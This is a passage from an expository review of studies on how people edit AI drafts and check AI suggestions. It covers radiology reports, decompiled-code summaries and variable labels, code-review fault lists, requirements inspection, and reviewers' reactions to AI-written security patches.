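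Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI drafts in live care at Northwestern Medicine's 12 hospitals in the United States. Radiologists could select the draft as a template in their usual dictation software. The researchers compared 11,980 reports made this way with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written earlier. Average time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 seconds to 159.8. The margin of error on this 29-second saving was 21.5 seconds. Times did not change over the same period for colleagues who didn't use the drafts, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. However, the study was not randomised, and radiologists may have chosen to use drafts for easier cases.

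Reviewers rated 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports made with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones. This comparison is weaker evidence because it only counts errors that somebody noticed.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues also measured the amount of editing, by dividing the number of words changed, inserted and deleted by the length of the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays. The formula above would predict a smaller time saving for the other X-rays, since their drafts were edited more, but the researchers found no clear difference in time saved. Some edits are very quick, such as deleting a whole sentence, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of editing time. The Northwestern team has since made a similar comparison with 52,230 CT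 studies, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025).

### Harder scans leave more to check

The kind of scan affects whether people gain speed or quality. In *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three junior and three mid-level radiologists to report on chest and abdominal CT scans with and without drafts from a model named Astra. The table gives their average reporting times.

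| Scan and radiologists | Without draft | With draft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, junior | 379.5 s | 271.5 s | 28% |
| Chest, mid-level | 539 s | 373 s | 31% |
| Abdomen, junior | 467 s | 391.5 s | 16% |
| Abdomen, mid-level | 442.5 s | 415 s | 6% |

The abdomen contains many organs, and unaided radiologists often leave out small abnormalities such as kidney cysts. Astra's drafts mentioned more of these, and each one took time to verify, which Wang and colleagues think explains the small time savings. The abdominal reports also improved. Two senior radiologists, who didn't know which reports had used a draft, scored those that had about 11% higher for completeness and about 9% higher for accuracy. The small amount of time saved by the mid-level group doesn't reflect this improvement. However, a completeness score doesn't show whether the extra findings mattered to the patient.

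The model and the radiologists sometimes missed different things. In one chest scan, Astra missed a small pouch in the windpipe, and the radiologist working alone missed a tiny lung nodule. The report they produced together covered nearly all the abnormalities.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, gave two specialists the location and size of each suspected tumour rather than a full draft. Over 30 cases, one specialist took a total of 27.9 minutes with the AI's findings and 42.9 without them, and the other took 80.5 and 101.0, but only the first specialist's saving was statistically significant. Both did the AI-assisted session first, so they may have remembered some cases when they later worked alone, which would make the saving look smaller than it was.

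Two other doctors in the study outlined tumours for treatment, from scratch or by correcting an AI outline. For one of them, the median time saving was 100%, meaning that in at least half the cases the AI outline took practically no recorded time. The recorded time covered only drawing, correcting or confirming an outline, not looking at the images, so a doctor who studied an outline for two minutes before accepting it would have the same recorded time as one who accepted it at a glance.

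### Very short reading times

Some studies report much larger savings on chest X-rays. In *Value of Using a Generative AI Model in Chest Radiography Reporting* (*Radiology*, 2025), Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues found that average reading time fell by 42%, from 34.2 seconds to 19.8, when five radiologists had AI-generated preliminary reports. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review by Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, notes that the study's corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer. The review calls the model KARA-CXR, while the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging calls it AIRead in *Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*.

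Diagnostic Imaging's accuracy figures are more informative than its time figures. The five radiologists' sensitivity (recall) ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them. The radiologist who scored lowest without drafts therefore gained at least 16.9 percentage points.

The five radiologists' specificity ranged from 84.9% to 93.4% without drafts and from 85.2% to 87.3% with them. The reader who had scored 93.4% must therefore have lost at least six points, and their false alarms nearly doubled. The drafts made the radiologists' specificity more similar by raising it for some and lowering it for at least one, which an average would hide.

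For example, three of the five radiologists had reported a nodule on one X-ray, a small spot that can be a sign of cancer. The draft mentioned scattered calcifications, small calcium deposits that are usually harmless. After reading it, four radiologists reported calcifications and only one kept the nodule. Most of them had abandoned their first opinion for the draft's, whichever was right. In a later study by the same group, radiologists accepted a growing share of drafts without changes over time, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers suggest that this reflects growing confidence, but it would also happen if radiologists gradually checked less.

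The fall was steeper still at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, where Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists report on 1,054 chest X-rays (*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*). The median time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for X-rays that the software classed as normal. The software detected possible findings, and the radiologist accepted or rejected each one before it went into a template, so no language model wrote these drafts.

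The size of this saving is doubtful. All the radiologists read the X-rays unaided first, then read the same ones with AI help at least four weeks later. The two sessions also used different timing systems, and the unaided times appear to be only in whole minutes, while the aided times are in seconds.

Sridharan and colleagues recorded how radiologists changed the software's findings but didn't measure accuracy. Radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases and added one in only 3.1%. The removals show that they were reading the suggestions. The low rate of additions means either that the software rarely missed anything or that the radiologists rarely looked for anything else, and a median of 12 seconds left little time to look.

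### How typical these results are

Reliable studies of people editing drafts are scarce. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 published studies and judged none to be at low risk of bias. In 66 studies, a model produced reports by itself, and in only 15, people supervised the drafting and used AI text in it. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers couldn't average any of the results. They rated the certainty of the evidence on time and editing effort as very low.

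The review found mixed effects on time. In one study of brain scans, AI help cut reading time from 61 seconds to 53. In another, radiologists edited impressions, the short conclusions at the end of a report. They took 18.3 seconds to edit the model's impressions, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologist baseline, and changed about 12 words instead of 6. Since words were changed in the baseline too, the comparison seems to be with editing a colleague's text rather than writing from scratch. In hospitals where trainees already write the first version, an AI draft can therefore take longer to fix than a trainee's, even if it is faster than writing from scratch.

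Time savings also depend on how many scans are normal. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues describe a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which software marked possible abnormalities. Reading time fell from 13.1 seconds to 10.8 for normal X-rays but didn't fall for those with findings. In Singapore, the reduction was 88% for scans with no findings and 43% for those with three or more. But juniors in Bai and colleagues' study still saved 16% on X-rays with at least three findings. A clinic that sees mostly healthy people may therefore gain more than a specialist ward, though the evidence is mixed.

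For a hospital considering drafts for X-rays, the time reductions of 15.5% at Northwestern and 18.3% in China are a better guide than 42% or more. Both come from working hospitals, and both studies had other radiologists assess the finished reports. Larger figures often come from weaker measurements. For example, the radiologists in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) self-reported that drafts cut their time from 26.25 minutes to 13.13.

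### Editing other kinds of writing

A draft that needs little editing doesn't always save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 patients with long-term illnesses. They changed only about 8% of the content and rated the drafts close to their own usual standard, yet reported no significant time saving. The researchers attribute this to physicians being responsible for every statement, and so having to check even the correct ones. In the formula, *k* was small but *r* was large. Radiologists are just as responsible for their reports, but they have to inspect the images with or without a draft. A physician who must look up the records behind each statement may be doing work that the draft created. This explanation is plausible, but the study included only three physicians and didn't time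 their work.

In personal writing, the wording matters as well as the facts. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, that 81 people wrote for the study. Participants wrote some texts alone from their own notes. For others, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the notes into a draft, and participants edited it to sound like themselves.

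The researchers measured style with a model that places texts by the same author close together. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style by about half a standard deviation. But the edited texts remained much closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote alone, and different people's edited texts resembled one another more than their unaided texts did. Participants didn't seem to notice, since they rated the edited texts as no less representative of their style than the texts they wrote alone.

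Similarly, Hong's five radiologists produced more similar results when they started from the same source. Uniform phrasing does little harm in a radiology report and may help the doctor reading it, but it is a loss in a wedding vow. The measure may exaggerate the distance between the unaided and edited texts, because participants wrote them on different subjects, and the style model may detect features that people don't care about.

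Participants also reported correcting the content of about 31% of the drafts, although the model had worked from their own notes. They rated writing alone as slightly more time-consuming and more effortful than editing, but the two-minute minimum for editing would have distorted any measured times. For similar texts in future, 58 participants preferred to edit a draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use the draft as it was. Baumler and colleagues didn't test whether friends or relatives, who know how the writer normally sounds, would notice the difference.

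## Summaries and labels that help people understand unfamiliar code

Security analysts often have to check a summary against code that is barely readable, whereas radiologists check a draft against an image they know how to read. Analysts get this code from a decompiler, a tool that turns a compiled file into code resembling the original. Decompiled code shows the program's steps but lacks the comments and most of the names, which were removed by compiling. Its variables (the named values a program works with) have placeholder names instead. *DIRE* (2019) gives VAR1 and VAR2 as examples and describes an early system for guessing the lost names. The decompiler also has to guess types, which indicate whether a value is a number, a piece of text or something else.

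AI models can often guess what is missing, because programmers tend to use the same names in similar code. In an example from Basque and colleagues' conference slides, the decompiler produced a function named sub_2609, with about twenty lines of arithmetic on values named v4, v5 and v6. An analyst can move on within seconds after reading the one-sentence summary beside it: the function decrypts a 64-bit block of data using TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm.

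However, the summary is slightly wrong. The code selects parts of the key in the same way as XTEA, a later version of TEA that produces different results. The error doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know that the function decrypts data, but anyone who relied on the summary to write their own decryption program would get gibberish.

### Summaries on request for whole programs

In Basque and colleagues' survey of 153 people who used language models, about two thirds found the models useful only some of the time, and about a quarter were more positive. The researchers recruited mostly through personal and professional contacts, so the survey describes how users work but doesn't measure how many analysts use AI.

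Of these people, 48 took part in the experiment. Half called themselves experts and had six years' experience on average, while the other half called themselves novices and had two. Each person analysed two programs written for the study, a server called RPC that carries out commands sent over a network and a file manager called Secrets that encrypts files. Each program had 26 functions, more than 400 lines of code and security weaknesses that let an intruder read a protected file. Without running the programs, participants had to explain in writing how to read that file.

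Each participant had AI help with one of the programs, chosen at random. They could right-click on a function to get a summary, better names, the name of a known algorithm, a list of possible vulnerabilities or notes on standard library code. They could also use a chat box. The default model was GPT-4o, and participants could switch to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or two others.

Participants made 1,517 requests, of which 625 were for summaries, 615 were for names and 75 were chat messages. The experiment therefore mostly tests short, on-demand references, but also includes a little live assistance.

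Two researchers separately scored each explanation out of eight, with one point for each of seven facts and one for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 98% of the points. Five of the fourteen facts across the two programs were the names of standard algorithms, which AI is good at identifying. When Basque and colleagues compared names for the 13 functions that implemented known algorithms, the models' names were right 85% of the time and people's 66%. (They call this difference significant but print a p-value of 0.4, presumably a misprint for 0.04.) For the other functions, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, but the difference was not significant. The measured benefit from AI might have been smaller if naming algorithms had earned fewer points.

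### What novices and experts gained

The main outcome was the "understanding rate", the score divided by the minutes taken. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% using the unrounded figures (p = 0.03). Experts' rates did not change significantly.

Basque and colleagues also give a rate of 0.06 for unaided novices, in a passage that checks whether the self-described experts were more skilled. That baseline would make the increase to 0.07 only about 17%. But 0.06 is probably the average over all of the novices' sessions, with and without AI. The midpoint of 0.04 and 0.07 is 0.055, which rounds to 0.06. The unaided scores in the same passage, 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, also match the averages for all sessions published elsewhere in the paper. So 0.04 is the more likely unaided rate, and the 98% increase still holds.

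Score per minute can't show whether novices became faster, more accurate or both, and Basque and colleagues don't report novices' scores and times separately for sessions with and without AI.

Results also varied widely around the average. Some novices with AI kept pace with the best experts, while others understood very little. Basque and colleagues ranked all participants by their points per minute with AI, and novices made up five of the top ten and nine of the bottom ten. The top ten averaged 0.17 points per minute and the bottom ten 0.02.

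Novices with AI did not differ significantly from experts, but with 24 people in each group this doesn't show that they were equal. The results also don't establish that novices gained more than experts. The researchers tested each group separately and found a significant gain only among novices, but showing that the gains differed would require comparing them directly, which they didn't do. The pattern is plausible because novices often gain most from AI in other kinds of work, but this study is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

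The experts' result also does not rule out a modest gain. Although each person worked both with and without AI, the statistical tests treated the two sets of sessions as if they came from different people. This gives up the main advantage of a crossover design and makes small effects harder to detect.

### Faster on standard code, slower on custom code

Experts worked at a different speed with AI on six individual functions. They were much faster on four of these, which implemented standard algorithms. Basque and colleagues write that AI decreased analysis time by 238%, but time cannot decrease by more than 100%. Their abstract gives the figure as 2.4×, so it is best read as a ratio of speeds. A function that took four minutes without AI would take about 1 minute 40 seconds with it, a reduction of 58%.

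The other two functions contained custom logic, and experts with AI spent at least three times as long on them. Basque and colleagues suggest that experts used the time they saved on routine code to study the unusual parts more closely. Alternatively, the AI's output on custom code may have been confusing and taken time to sort out. The timings fit either explanation, but only the first would be a benefit.

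Asking the AI to find vulnerabilities was the least successful way of using it. Three participants reported a buffer overflow (a bug in which a program writes past the end of its storage) that did not exist, each after the model suggested it. They spent more than twice the average time on the functions involved, and all three submitted an incorrect solution early.

Such cases were rare, though. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained a misunderstanding, and ten of those came from people working without AI. EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, says in a summary that AI suggestions caused false leads in about 20% of sessions. The paper does not support this, because the 20% includes the ten misunderstandings from people working without AI.

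Afterwards, 44 of the 48 participants agreed that AI had helped them understand functions faster. So at least 20 of the 24 experts agreed, even though experts' overall rate hardly changed. They may have been right, because the question was about functions and they did get through some functions faster. But a manager who read only these answers would expect experts to finish whole programs sooner, which the experiment doesn't show.

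### Names people choose and names they are given

Participants with AI ended up with more names, comments and types in their decompiled code. Experts averaged 84 with AI and 54 without it, while novices averaged 67 and 41. These increases of 56% and 63% are smaller than the increase of at least 66% reported in the paper's abstract.

The extra labels did not clearly help. People who added more labels by hand tended to score higher (p = 0.01), but labels added by the model showed no such relationship (p = 0.34). Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name is a way of understanding code, because an analyst has to decide what a function does before naming it. The analyst can skip that decision when a model supplies the name.

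This is a reasonable idea, but the correlation can't confirm it. Analysts who understand a program well have more to write down, so their labels could result from understanding rather than cause it. The models' labels may also have been less accurate or less relevant. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some analysts the models' labels and asking others to choose their own after reading the same summaries.

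Participants tended to have higher understanding rates when they read a summary and then renamed the function themselves, which happened 154 times. This suggests using summaries as a starting point for one's own notes, which is easy to try.

Successful participants also tended to ask about a function the first time they opened it. Those who made all their requests on the first visit averaged 0.13 points per minute, compared with 0.08 for all AI users. The top ten made about 1.7 requests per function and the bottom ten about 3.4. Repeated requests may be a sign of difficulty, since people who are stuck return to a function and ask again. These figures therefore don't show that asking early or asking less makes people better analysts.

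### Fixed labels on single functions

Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, tested a narrower kind of help, labels from a model called DIRTY that is trained to predict the names and types of variables in decompiled code. DIRTY can't write summaries or answer questions. The labels were already in the code when participants opened it, so the study tested them purely as a reference.

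The 40 participants were 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person, all with some experience of reverse engineering. Each read four functions of up to 50 lines from widely used open-source software and answered two questions about each. These were typical of what an analyst would want to know, such as what value a function can return. For each function, the participant was randomly assigned either the plain decompiler output or the version with DIRTY's labels.

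Labels had no significant effect on accuracy. Using a model that accounts for differences between people and between questions, Yang and colleagues estimated that labels reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 7%. (The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.) The 95% confidence interval, calculated from their standard error, runs from 40% lower odds to 45% higher. If people would get 60% of answers right without labels, they might get about 47% to 68% right with them. The experiment can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy or a serious loss.

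The result for time is more informative. Answers took 26.3 seconds longer with labels, with a standard error of 16.9 seconds. The 95% interval is

26.3 ± 1.96 × 16.9, or about −7 to +59 seconds.

Since the interval includes zero, the slowdown could be due to chance, but any benefit is probably small. The interval ranges from labels saving about 7 seconds per question, or less than a minute over all eight, to labels adding almost a minute per question, or about eight minutes in total.

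These intervals apply to the eight questions in the study. They don't account for labels helping with some functions and hindering with others, which seems to have happened. For a function that joins two file paths, people with labels answered more accurately in about the same time. For a function that looks up an item in a list, among people who answered one of the questions correctly, those with labels took about three and a half minutes longer. DIRTY had named a variable in that function "ret", a common abbreviation for "return value", but the function never returned it. An analyst looking for the possible return values would have had to work out that the name was wrong.

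### The postorder question

Yang and colleagues' clearest example of harm involved a function named postorder, which moves through a tree (a branching structure of linked items) and runs another function on each item. Participants had to match postorder's three inputs to their purposes.

| Real purpose | Decompiler alone | With DIRTY's labels |
|---|---|---|
| The tree | a1, a pointer to some data | t, a tree |
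| The function to run on each item | a2, a function | e, a pointer of no particular type |
| Extra information for that function | a3, a number | cmp, a comparison function |

DIRTY correctly predicted that the inputs included a tree and a function, but it attached the function label to the wrong input. A later line, e(cmp, t), runs e and gives it cmp and t, so e must be the function.

Almost everyone who saw the plain output answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw labels answered incorrectly (p = 0.011). One such result among eight questions could be due to chance, but that explanation is less convincing because Yang and colleagues had expected the labels to cause confusion here and had asked participants to explain their answers.

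In their explanations, people who answered correctly said they had looked at how the code used each input. One wrote, "I ignored the types and looked at the use." People who answered incorrectly said they had mostly relied on the labels, and one of them wrote, "The main giveaway is the naming." Both groups were given the same code, including the line that settled the question. People don't always know how they reached an answer, so these accounts may be incomplete, but they fit the pattern of mistakes well.

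The decompiler had correctly identified a2 as a function and shown this in the code, but DIRTY's output replaced that type with an uninformative one. Participants with labels were therefore given a misleading clue and also lost a reliable one. A tool could avoid part of this problem by showing the model's guess next to the decompiler's type instead of overwriting it.

Bad names in code can mislead readers, whether a person or an AI chose them. Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, gave nine professional developers six pieces of working code, with either the original names or single letters. For three of the six pieces, the original names brought no significant benefit, because programmers had chosen poor or even misleading ones. In a thesis on the same work, Avidan concludes that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones. Readers who see a placeholder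 such as a2 at least know that they have to work out its meaning themselves.

### People preferred the names anyway

Participants in Yang and colleagues' study rated each input's name and type on a five-point scale from "prevented" to "provided immediate" understanding. They rated DIRTY's names about one point higher than the decompiler's, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Their ratings of the types did not differ significantly.

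People's ratings of the names had no significant relationship with their accuracy. People who rated the types more favourably were slightly less likely to answer correctly, but the correlation was only about 0.1, so trust in the labels explains very little of the variation in accuracy.

The mismatch between opinion and performance ran the other way on one of the four functions, which copies data and can reverse the sign of a number. People with DIRTY's labels answered more accurately and faster than those without, yet many complained that the types had hindered them. Perhaps they noticed the wrong labels and didn't credit the ones that helped. Whatever the reason, asking analysts whether they like a labelling tool is a poor way to find out whether it works.

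Developers of naming tools usually measure how closely the guessed names match the ones in the original code. Yang and colleagues compared several such measures with people's performance. By most of them, people took longer on functions whose names were closer to the originals. This doesn't show that better names slow people down, because there were only four functions, and the same pattern would appear if a difficult one happened to get good names. Three of the measures gave identical correlations because they ranked the four functions in the same order. The safer conclusion is that a buyer can't tell from a high match score whether analysts will work faster.

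### Why the two studies differ

The two experiments seem to disagree, but they tested different things.

| | Basque and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Summaries, names and other help on request | Variable names and types already in the code |
| Model | GPT-4o by default, or another chat model | DIRTY, trained to predict names and types |
| Code | Two programs of 26 functions each | Four functions of up to 50 lines |
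| Original function names | Removed | Kept |
| Task | Explain how to break in (about 70 minutes) | Answer eight short questions |
| Result | Novices' score per minute roughly doubled, with no clear change for experts | No clear change in accuracy or time |

The function names may matter most here. Both groups in Yang and colleagues' study could see names such as "postorder" and "buffer_append_path_len", which largely reveal what the functions do. Analysts of real malware seldom have these names. The experiment therefore measured what variable names and types add when the reader already has a good label for the function. Basque and colleagues' participants saw names such as sub_2609, so they could learn a lot from even a one-line summary.

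Summaries can also help in more ways when the task covers a whole program. An analyst facing 26 unfamiliar functions has to decide which ones deserve attention, and a summary can help rule out the rest. In Yang and colleagues' study, somebody had already chosen the function and often the exact lines to examine, so a label could help only with close reading, where a small mistake matters most.

Letting people request summaries may have an advantage over fixed labels, because they can ask for one when they are stuck and ignore the feature when they aren't. Fixed labels are shown to everyone, including readers who would have done better without them. But no one has isolated this effect, because the two studies also differ in their models, code and tasks.

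Research on ordinary source code gives some support to the idea that fixed explanations slow people down. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 Python programmers judge whether assertions, lines of code that check a function's result, were correct. Some assertions came with a comment written by an older OpenAI model. Programmers took about 94 seconds without a comment and 115 seconds with one that described the assertion exactly, but they were not significantly more accurate with the comment.

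When comments left out part of what the assertion checked, programmers' accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That gap could be due to chance, but the programmers were also significantly more confident. An incomplete explanation may be harder to catch than a false one because everything in it is true.

*COMCAT* (2024), by contrast, reported that comprehension improved by up to 12% for 87% of participants when expert knowledge guided a language model towards the comments most likely to help. The typical gain was smaller than 12%, but the result suggests that a few well-chosen comments may work better than comments on everything.

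Studies that only collect ratings can't establish whether summaries and labels help people understand code. In *BinXSight* (2026), 27 experienced reverse engineers and doctoral students rated AI summaries of whole programs favourably. They analysed each program themselves before rating its summary. This put them in a good position to spot mistakes, but their ratings can't show how much time the summary would have saved someone who hadn't yet analysed the program.

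The error rates from both experiments are probably too high for summaries written today, because models have improved. A current chat model that could see the whole postorder function would probably notice that the code runs e, and might well get the labels right. The best AI agents that Doria and colleagues tested solved each of Basque and colleagues' two programs in about 11 minutes without human help. The way people use labels is less likely to have changed, and an analyst who has seen fifty correct labels in a row has less reason to check the next one.

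Neither experiment tested summaries prepared in advance for every function in a whole program without its original names, which is what many organisations would supply. A study could give some analysts a file with these summaries and others the same file without them, then report scores and times separately. A third group could get summaries only on request, which would show whether it is better to prepare them for everyone or let analysts ask.

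## Lists of suspected faults for people to check

An analyst with a summary of every function still has to decide which ones to examine closely. A list of suspected faults already identifies which functions to examine, so the analyst's remaining work is to judge the entries and search for faults the list omits.

Editing a draft involves both tasks too, but gaps in a draft are easier to see. A chest X-ray report normally covers the heart, lungs and bones, so a radiologist can notice when a draft leaves out the bones. A fault list has no standard contents, so someone reading a list of ten faults can't tell from the list whether the program contains twenty more.

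### How a list can raise precision and lower recall

Suppose a program contains 20 faults. A reviewer working alone reports 16 problems, 12 of which are real. An equally skilled reviewer starts from a list of 11 entries, 10 of which are real. He accepts all 11, looks quickly through the rest of the program and finds one more fault.

| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 16 | 12 |
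| Real faults among them | 12 | 11 |
| Precision | 75% | 92% |
| Recall | 60% | 55% |

The second report looks better to the programmer because it contains one false alarm instead of four. But it misses nine faults instead of eight, and the programmer can't see the missed faults.

The recall of someone working from a list is

recall = *La* + (1 − *L*)*u*

where *L* is the share of real faults that are on the list, *a* is the share of those that the person accepts, and *u* is the share of unlisted faults that the person finds. Here *L* is 0.5, *a* is 1 and *u* is 0.1, which gives 55%. If the second reviewer had searched for the unlisted faults as thoroughly as the first, *u* would have been 0.6 and recall would have reached 80%. The list does harm only if he finds fewer than two of the ten unlisted faults.

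Real tools can make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI code reviewers on known defects, found that 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but that it detected only 8.1% of the defects. A team that judged the tool by its comments would think well of it, because the comments don't show what it missed.

Low precision wastes the time of the people checking. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying outsiders to report security faults after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports that were confirmed below 5%. At 5%, someone who spends half an hour on each report needs ten hours, on average, to find one real fault.

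Asking more models to check the entries may not solve this. In one case in *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to argue against the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

### Code review by 29 professional developers

The perfect list described earlier, which saved no time, came from an experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Each developer reviewed one short program unaided, another with a review written by GPT-4, and a third with the perfect list. The researchers wrote the perfect list themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it had been generated automatically. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own.

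The researchers planted 48 faults in the programs, such as duplicated code, wrong documentation and logic errors. Only 18 of the 29 developers finished all three reviews. The researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each condition, selected so that every condition included the same programs.

| Average per review | No list | GPT-4's list | Perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on the list | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
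| Listed problems kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually all |
| Total time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers with GPT-4's list reported more problems but did not find more of the planted faults. The extra problems tended to be less serious. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted faults averaged 2.2. The other problems averaged 1.8 when unaided developers had found them and 1.6 when they came from GPT-4. One of GPT-4's comments suggested explaining code that was already fairly clear, but GPT-4 missed that a number converter used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which need base 16.

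The severity ratings are rough, because the two raters agreed only weakly (weighted kappa 0.315). Most of the planted faults made the code harder to maintain but didn't make it behave wrongly, although Tufano and colleagues call them "high-severity". The results therefore apply more to general code quality than to dangerous bugs.

Developers kept most of GPT-4's points. Tufano and colleagues report a share of 89%, presumably by averaging the percentages for each review, since 7.1 out of 8.8 is 81%. Only the planted faults had an answer key, so the high share could mean that the suggestions were good or that the developers checked them leniently.

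We can use the formula to estimate roughly how well the developers searched for what GPT-4 had missed. GPT-4's lists contained 42% of the planted faults on average. If developers kept all of those and ended up with 50%, they found only about one in seven of the rest. Unaided developers found half of all the planted faults. If developers with the lists had also found half of the unlisted faults, their total would have been 71%. The gap may be partly because the faults GPT-4 missed were also harder for people to find. But developers with GPT-4's list also commented on fewer different lines of code (371, compared with 484 for unaided developers), which fits the anchoring on listed places described earlier.

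These figures are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published regression runs from GPT-4's list halving a developer's odds of finding a planted fault to about doubling them. If unaided developers find 50% of the faults, developers with such a list might find between 33% and 66%.

None of the differences in time or confidence was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that lists slow people down, but it does make a large time saving look unlikely. Developers with the perfect list spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote every comment themselves. The researchers discarded the times for 13 of the 72 reviews because of obvious measurement errors.

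The perfect list is the most useful condition for predicting how better models would affect developers' work. A better model could produce a list closer to the perfect one, and developers would report more of the real faults. But they would still have to check each entry, so they might not finish sooner. Developers who had used an accurate tool for months might check less and finish sooner, but a single session can't show this.

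Tufano and colleagues recommend reviewing the code by hand first, then using the list as a further check. This should keep *u* in the formula close to its unaided level. They did not test this order, and it would take longer than an unaided review.

### Inspecting requirements with ChatGPT

People also look for faults in requirements, the written statements of what software must do. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer engineering students to find "smells", signs of a possible problem such as vague wording or two requirements with conflicting numbers. The students also had to decide whether each smell was harmful.

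The experiment was a crossover. In the first session, half the students used ChatGPT while inspecting 40 requirements for the video game Arkanoid. A week later, the other half used it while inspecting 39 requirements for the game Snake. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

This was live assistance, with no prepared list. A ready-made list might have worked better or worse.

Students' detection scores were about 8% lower with ChatGPT. The score was F1, averaged over nine types of smell. F1 combines missed smells and false alarms, so the result doesn't show which of the two increased. The 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals) for the two conditions overlap, so Broccia and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT worsens detection is stronger than their data support. They found no significant change in the time taken and practically no effect on how well students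 judged whether the smells they had found were harmful.

Scores were more than 10% higher in the second session, which Broccia and colleagues attribute to practice. But everyone inspected the Arkanoid document first and the Snake document second, so scores may have risen because the Snake document was easier. This affects the comparison between working with and without ChatGPT less, because half the students used ChatGPT on each document.

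The researchers also report that students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between sessions, while those who started with it improved by 6% or 7% (the paper gives both figures). They suggest that relying on ChatGPT early on made it harder to learn to inspect requirements.

This is plausible, but the design gives it little support. Two groups and two sessions produce only four average scores, which aren't enough to separate the effect of using ChatGPT, the change between sessions, a difference in skill between the groups and a lasting effect of starting with ChatGPT without an assumption about at least one of them. Broccia and colleagues balanced the groups using students' ratings of their own skill, so equal skill is a reasonable assumption but not guaranteed. A third session in which everyone worked unaided on the same document would have tested the idea more directly.

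### Security patches that reviewers believe AI wrote

People may treat a suggestion differently when they think it came from AI. Many tools that look for security faults also propose patches, which are code changes that remove the faults. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) tested how reviewers choose between two patches and whether learning who wrote them changes the choice.

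Participants saw four real faults in Java programs, each with one patch from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All eight patches had passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked them by hand. After choosing a patch, participants read a false statement that a person had written one of the two and a language model had written the other, and they could then change their choice. The false labels let the researchers vary the stated author without changing the quality of the patches.

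The analysis covers 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Participants switched to the other patch in 32 of 186 cases (17%) when the label attributed their chosen patch to a model, and in 12 of 186 (6%) when it attributed the patch to a person. The statistical test treats these decisions as independent although each participant made four, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.004 suggests.

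Students accounted for almost all of the difference. Professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases with each label. This doesn't show that experience removes the bias, because with so few cases the data are compatible with a difference of about 13 percentage points in either direction, which is as large as the gap among students.

The bias was also limited. Participants kept 83% of the patches they believed a model had written, and 73% of the explanations they gave after seeing the label didn't comment on where the patches came from. Their ratings of the patches were a better guide to their first choices. The odds of their choosing a patch were about 2.6 times as high with each extra point they gave it for preserving the program's existing functions, and about 2.5 times as high with each extra point for how well they understood the fix.

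Every patch in Iannone and colleagues' experiment worked, so switching did no harm, and the experiment can't show whether the label helps people catch faulty patches. A label that makes people more suspicious would be useful if many of the patches were faulty, but would waste time if nearly all were sound.

### Automated review in the workplace

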